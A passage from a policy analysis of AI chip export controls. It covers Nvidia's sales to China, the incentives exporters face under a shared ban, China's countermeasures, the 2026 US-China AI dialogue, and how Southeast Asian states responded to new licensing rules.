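Chip scarcity also leads some companies in the industry to oppose exports. In October 2025 the US Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before selling to China. Amazon and Microsoft, both major buyers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported it. Nvidia objected that the bill could let private Americans overturn the government's licensing decisions. The provision did not become law, but the January rule contains a milder version of it.

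On balance, the evidence favours withholding new chips from China, at least while other customers will buy all that Nvidia can make. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter after Kress's announcement without any data centre sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But the same summary puts Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies at $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier. If demand fell in the United States and Europe, Nvidia would have many chips to sell and a much stronger reason to press for access to China.

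### Exporters in other countries

Some of the other companies that a chip ban depends on have more to lose than Nvidia. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and has recently provided around two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's, and neither company has growth elsewhere comparable to Nvidia's to offset the lost sales. A treaty that treated all exporters alike would therefore cost the Netherlands and Japan more, relative to the size of the companies involved, than it would cost the United States. South Korea's memory makers can sell their best memory to Nvidia instead of Huawei, so a ban on selling it to Huawei costs them little for now. But Samsung and SK Hynix also own large factories in China, which Beijing could retaliate against.

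### What shared rules would change

When one country restricts exports alone, its companies can fairly complain that foreign competitors will take the business. American toolmakers can make this complaint about servicing Chinese factories, which ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to do. Common rules would resolve it, but exporters would still face competition from companies based in the state outside the agreement, so Nvidia could still complain about losing sales to Huawei.

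Each exporting state would still be tempted to sell. Suppose two states make all the chips, and outsiders would pay them a total of $12 billion a year in profit. Each state values the safety it gets from withholding the chips at $8 billion a year, but any large sale by either of them destroys that benefit for both. The table shows what one state gains:

| | The other state keeps the ban | The other state sells |
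| --- | --- | --- |
| It keeps the ban | $8bn | $0 |
| It sells | $12bn | $6bn |

Each state does better by selling, whatever the other does, but if both sell, each gets $6 billion instead of the $8 billion it would get if both kept the ban. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than $4 billion a year would deter either state from breaking the ban first. Once one had broken it, deterring the other would take a penalty of more than $6 billion, so the ban could then collapse quickly.

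A shortage of chips makes it less tempting to sell to outsiders. If members' own companies would buy every chip, a state that sells to an outsider gains only the extra that the outsider will pay. Nvidia's licensed Chinese customers did not pay extra to cover the 25% tariff, so Nvidia had to absorb it. Smugglers' customers do pay a premium, though, so a government that allowed open sales of the newest chips might get a good price for them.

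Governments can also have their own reasons to relax a ban. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would raise at most $600 million, which is trivial in the US federal budget but still gives officials a stake in exports. Trade negotiations probably mattered more. A government that uses a safety restriction as a bargaining chip has to be willing to give it up, and Caixin describes the H20 licence requirement as an important bargaining chip in the US-China tariff dispute. Trump allowed H200 sales after a summit with President Xi.

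Huang's lobbying also helped. Ya Libnan reports that he lobbied for months before the January easing. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia's board has since set up a committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognises that national security is changing the company's markets in major ways, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This suggests that Nvidia has become more cautious, but a change of management is a weak basis for a policy that has to last decades.

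### Chemical companies had something else to sell

The chemical industry was in an easier position during the ozone negotiations. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only around 2% of its revenue. It came to support international limits in 1986, partly because limits in the United States alone would have helped its foreign competitors. It could also make substitutes and sell them at higher prices. Customers who could no longer buy CFCs would still need refrigerants, and would quite possibly buy them from DuPont.

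A ban on chip exports leads Chinese customers to buy from Huawei instead. Nvidia has tried to sell them weaker substitutes, such as the H800 and H20, but the United States eventually restricted those too. Chips weak enough to be harmless are also of little use for training large models.

Chips with built-in controls, as Aguirre and Belfield propose, would be a closer equivalent. If a treaty required its members to replace their old chips with verifiable ones, the manufacturers could make a lot of money. Nvidia currently opposes such controls. It warns that tracking or throttling mechanisms could create security weaknesses and put customers off, and notes that the Chinese government publicly questioned the H20's safety after American lawmakers proposed such mechanisms. A requirement that covered every chip maker would at least stop customers from switching to a rival that left the controls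 out.

### Making restrictions last

Parties could compensate exporters. If the chips Nvidia sold to China earned its usual margin of about 75%, replacing the profit on $2.4 billion of quarterly sales would cost roughly $7 billion a year before the tariff. Few taxpayers would agree to pay that to a company with a quarterly profit of $65 billion. Compensation makes more sense for ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose losses are proportionately larger, and because the other parties depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments to enforce the ban.

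Members could also guarantee demand among themselves, for example by having their governments promise to buy any advanced chips or machines that the ban leaves unsold. Nvidia already does something similar for its customers. It has promised to pay about $36 billion for cloud capacity if its partners cannot find other users, and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the costs of data centres for OpenAI's use. Public guarantees would suit an agreement that only keeps chips from outsiders, but would work against one like MIRI's, which also limits how many chips members make.

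Longer notice of new restrictions would reduce losses like the $4.5 billion charge, which arose because Nvidia had already made or ordered H20s when the licence requirement arrived. But it would also give outsiders time to stockpile, as Huawei did with Samsung's memory. Parties could publish in advance the performance levels at which they would restrict future chips, so that companies did not design products for a market that was about to close.

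Parties could pay any charge on permitted exports into a common fund, so that governments do not profit from relaxing the rules. They could use the fund to compensate the exporters that lose most, or to help poorer members comply.

The most important rule would be that no party may relax the restrictions alone. Within a year, the United States restricted the H20, allowed it again and then allowed the H200, without a vote in Congress or any ally's consent. If a large majority of the parties had to agree to relax a ban, an exporter would have to persuade many governments instead of one president. A government could still break the treaty, but it would have to do so openly, and the others could respond by withholding the memory or machines its chip makers need.

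## China's response: do restrictions deter states from joining?

Even if every party complied with a trade ban, it could still fail by making outsiders less willing to join. Critics of the American chip controls often say the controls have had this effect on China. They argue that denial has convinced Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold their country back, so they build what they cannot buy. If the critics are right, a trade clause in an AI agreement might make outsiders more determined to develop their own technology instead of joining. China is an imperfect test because nobody has offered to lift the controls if it joined an agreement, but it does show how a large state behaves when others restrict its access.

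### How Beijing reads the controls

The day after BIS announced the first controls in October 2022, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of abusing them to preserve its dominance in technology. Two months later China filed a WTO complaint, which has not led to a ruling. In March 2023 President Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain and suppress China in every way.

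The message had changed little by November 2026, when a reporter asked Mao about the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. According to China News Service (2026), Mao called AI the common wealth of humanity and said nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

American officials have given this reading some support. A few weeks before the 2022 controls, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Sullivan later denied that the controls were a technology blockade, arguing that they cover a small part of trade. They do, but within that part they are meant to keep China behind, so Chinese officials can reasonably call them containment. A government that believes a restriction is meant to limit its rise will not expect concessions on AI safety to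 end it.

### Did the controls cause China's countermeasures?

| Chinese measure | Before October 2022 | Since then | Likely role of the chip controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for domestic chips | A national investment fund in 2014 and production targets in 2015 | A third round of the fund in 2024, worth about $47.5 billion | Made an existing policy more urgent |
| Limits on buying Nvidia's chips | No general limit | Warnings about the H20 in 2025, few H200 imports approved in 2026 | Probably the main cause |
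| Controls on rare earths and other minerals | Export quotas, and a dispute with Japan in 2010 | Licences and bans from 2023, much wider in 2025 | Prompted some of them; tariffs prompted others |
| Proposals for global AI governance | A 2017 plan to help set international AI rules | A global initiative in 2023, a proposed world organisation in 2025 | Affected the wording more than the policy |

China would have subsidised its chip makers even without export controls. The controls did more to change demand, because Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Huawei's slower chips while they could freely buy Nvidia's. The controls also limited what the subsidies could achieve, because Chinese factories could not get the best chipmaking machines. So the controls pushed China towards self-sufficiency, but that doesn't mean China has more chips than it would have had without them.

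China's limits on buying Nvidia's chips are better evidence for the critics, because they came after Washington had relaxed its policy. In July 2025, when the United States agreed to license the H20, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on television that China would not get even Nvidia's third-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting. Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20. Chinese officials also wanted to protect Huawei, and might have wanted to even without US export controls. Still, a government whose companies are short of chips would be unlikely to refuse them unless it expected the supplier to cut it off again.

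Once a supplier has cut a customer off, the customer may not want to depend on it again, even on good terms. This is a problem for any treaty that offers chips as a reward.

China's mineral controls have had different causes. In December 2024 China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The ban came one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment, and those restrictions almost certainly triggered it. Chips had little to do with China's decision in April 2025 to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. That decision came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

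China's broadest measure, announced in October 2025, resembled the American foreign direct product rule. It would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would have judged case by case whether the materials could go into advanced chips. China announced the rule ten days after the United States extended its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies, but a rule this detailed must have taken longer to prepare. China then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments have extended the truce until 10 January 2027.

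China could retaliate against chip restrictions by withholding rare earths. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and makers of chip equipment need them. States outside the ozone treaty had no comparable way to retaliate. Parties to an AI agreement would be wise to build up stocks and develop other sources before they stopped selling chips to a state that could cut off their supply.

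China's proposals for AI governance are the weakest evidence that restrictions deter states from joining agreements. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after BIS tightened its chip controls. The text opposes exclusive groups and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain, which clearly refers to such controls. But the forum where Xi spoke had been planned long before, and China had said since 2017 that it wanted to help write international AI rules. The controls have turned China against groups led by the United States, but they don't seem to have turned it against international rules in general, which it has promoted more than the United States has.

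### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting complained of American restrictions and suppression.

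The two sides agreed on nothing substantial in Geneva. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi declared that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although the United States had not eased its chip controls. China was evidently willing to make a promise about AI without getting chips in return, but it gave up very little by making this one.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments discussed AI alongside trade negotiations. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI a few days before the Washington summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of the regular trade consultations. Officials who negotiate tariffs were thus also discussing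 AI safety, which would make it easy to link the two.

At the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their announcements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government accepted any limit on its AI developers. It is not clear what counts as an incident or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also ruled out anything more ambitious, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue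 and incident channel*, 2026).

The next exchange was due in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects in a commentary reprinted in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: agreeing on how to grade risks, settling which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither list includes export controls, which had dominated the Chinese side's agenda in Geneva.

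The exchange probably did not happen on time. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and a week later Caixin still described it as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the exchange had taken place.

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but the Chinese account mentions no such agreement. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

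BIS had announced its restrictions on remote access only three days before this meeting. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. New chip restrictions did not stop China from talking about AI safety. It is much harder to judge whether they make China less willing to accept binding limits, because the United States has not proposed any.

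### Trading chips for safety

In the most direct bargain, the United States would ease its chip controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures, giving each side what it wanted in Geneva. A treaty's trade clause is a standing offer of this kind to any state that accepts the treaty's limits. It gives governments a reason to accept expensive limits, whereas appeals to common interests may not.

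However, a government could drop its promise after receiving the chips, and the supplier could not take them back. Parties could reduce that risk by delivering chips in batches, each after a successful inspection. A state that expects chips in return for precautions also has a reason to delay precautions it would have taken anyway.

Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Singer argues that China now has its own reasons to care about extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled Anthropic's own. Singer would begin with how to test models for dangerous abilities, and would set clear limits on what each side reveals. For example, neither government would share its methods for getting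 models to disclose sensitive data.

This argument is persuasive for testing and incident warnings, which require little of a country and help it even if others do nothing. It is less persuasive for a cap on training, where each government would be tempted to free-ride. Shared fear might overcome that temptation, but it would have to be much greater than either government has shown.

Another argument, associated with the Brookings Institution, is that export controls should be kept out of the talks. The two governments disagree about the controls so deeply that the subject could dominate every meeting, as it nearly did in Geneva. On this view, other work should not wait for a trade over the controls, whether or not such a trade would be a good idea. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information but warns that distrust could get in the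 way, according to EconoTimes.

The published agendas for 2026 are close to the Brookings approach, which seems the most sensible one for now. Negotiators could not keep to it if they wanted an agreement with a trade clause, because such a clause decides who may buy chips. They would have to discuss chip sales eventually, preferably after the two countries had tested a way to verify each other's promises.

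### Reactions in the newly licensed countries

The November 2026 rule offers a second test, because the United States also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of these countries is a US rival, and most of their governments responded by offering to cooperate.

Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies that used a Singapore connection to evade other countries' laws. They also began discussing with American officials how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, said the country did not want to be a hub for moving chips on to China and would examine its data centres more closely. It also reports that Indonesia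 said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects. Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there at the FBI's request and found server racks with no AI chips in them. Any response from Brazil's government seems to have attracted little attention.

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). In December he told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips. He asked the United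 States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). A treaty with a shared chip registry would routinely give host governments this information.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was also willing to cooperate, within limits. He accepted an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. This condition seems to be separate from the new licences. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip industry. But Malaysia would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). On 6 December Anwar called the situation quite worrying but under control (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip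 export restrictions* (2026)).

Restrictions therefore did not drive these governments away in the first three weeks. They need American chips, they can still get licences, and Washington asked them mainly to prevent smuggling, which burdens them much less than limits on their own AI industries would. But Anwar's refusal suggests that if treaty parties demanded that Malaysia exclude Chinese investors, they might lose a host country whose help they need. Chinese factories that opened there could then supply chips to other outsiders.

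### The complaint from poorer states

Poorer states object instead that rich countries will keep the benefits of AI for themselves. China has taken up their cause. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has long faced a similar complaint. It promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but many of them think suppliers have been too reluctant to share it. India has called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

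A state with no advanced AI developers would give up almost nothing by agreeing to limit them. It might join without a threat, as long as inspections were cheap and members got something useful in return. Denying it chips would make little sense unless it hosted data centres for others or passed chips on. If such a state stayed out, the most likely reason would be that it could not meet the parties' entry conditions, such as running an expert regulator or buying expensive security equipment.

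### What would make exclusion an invitation

A state outside an agreement can see a trade restriction as pressure to join only if it is allowed to join, and the United States has never paired its controls with an offer to let China join one. A rival must also be able to meet the conditions for joining, such as a cap on training runs that inspectors can check. China would probably object to intrusive inspections, but it could at least decide whether access to the chips was worth accepting them.

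Members would need to accept the same limits themselves. Otherwise the agreement would be what Beijing calls containment, even if its stated purpose were safety. This condition is currently the hardest to meet because Trump opposes global rules.

Finally, the state has to believe that it will get the chips after it joins and keep getting them. In the earlier illustration, full access to chips was worth $10 billion a year to an outsider and membership cost $6 billion. Now suppose that the state can make some of its own chips and would bear the cost of membership even if the parties broke their word.

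| Share of its needs the state can meet itself | Yearly value of the parties' chips | Chance of lasting access that it needs before joining pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10bn | More than 60% |
| 20% | $8bn | More than 75% |
| 30% | $7bn | More than 86% |
| 40% | $6bn | None is high enough |

The last column is the cost of joining divided by the value of the chips. A long embargo could change this ratio. It gives the outsider time to build factories, which lowers the value of the parties' chips, and a history of sudden cut-offs makes the outsider doubt that access would last. China's refusal of licensed Nvidia chips suggests that both effects have begun. Parties would therefore do better to offer terms of entry when they first impose a ban than to add them years later.

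### Telling deterrence from attraction

If a state did join, it would still be hard to say whether the ban or the benefits had persuaded it. The ozone treaty provides examples of both. China and India held out at first, partly because substitutes for CFCs would be expensive. The parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered a good deal, though the ban on imports from outsiders was already in force. For South Korea, the threat of trade restrictions seems to have been the main reason for joining. It had been expanding its CFC production but decided that losing export markets would cost more than joining.

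The same kind of evidence would help show why a state joined an AI agreement. If a state applied soon after the parties cut off its chips, and the benefits of membership had not changed, the ban would be the likely cause. If it put up with the ban for years and applied only after the parties offered compute, money or a vote, the offer would be the better explanation. Its demands in the negotiations would also be evidence, as would its later conduct, since a state that joined only to escape the ban would be tempted to leave once it could make enough chips itself.

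To show that a ban had backfired, critics would need evidence that the outsider rejected terms it had previously been willing to consider, or terms that similar states had accepted without facing a ban. Heavy spending by the outsider on its own chips would not be enough, since China was already doing that before 2022.
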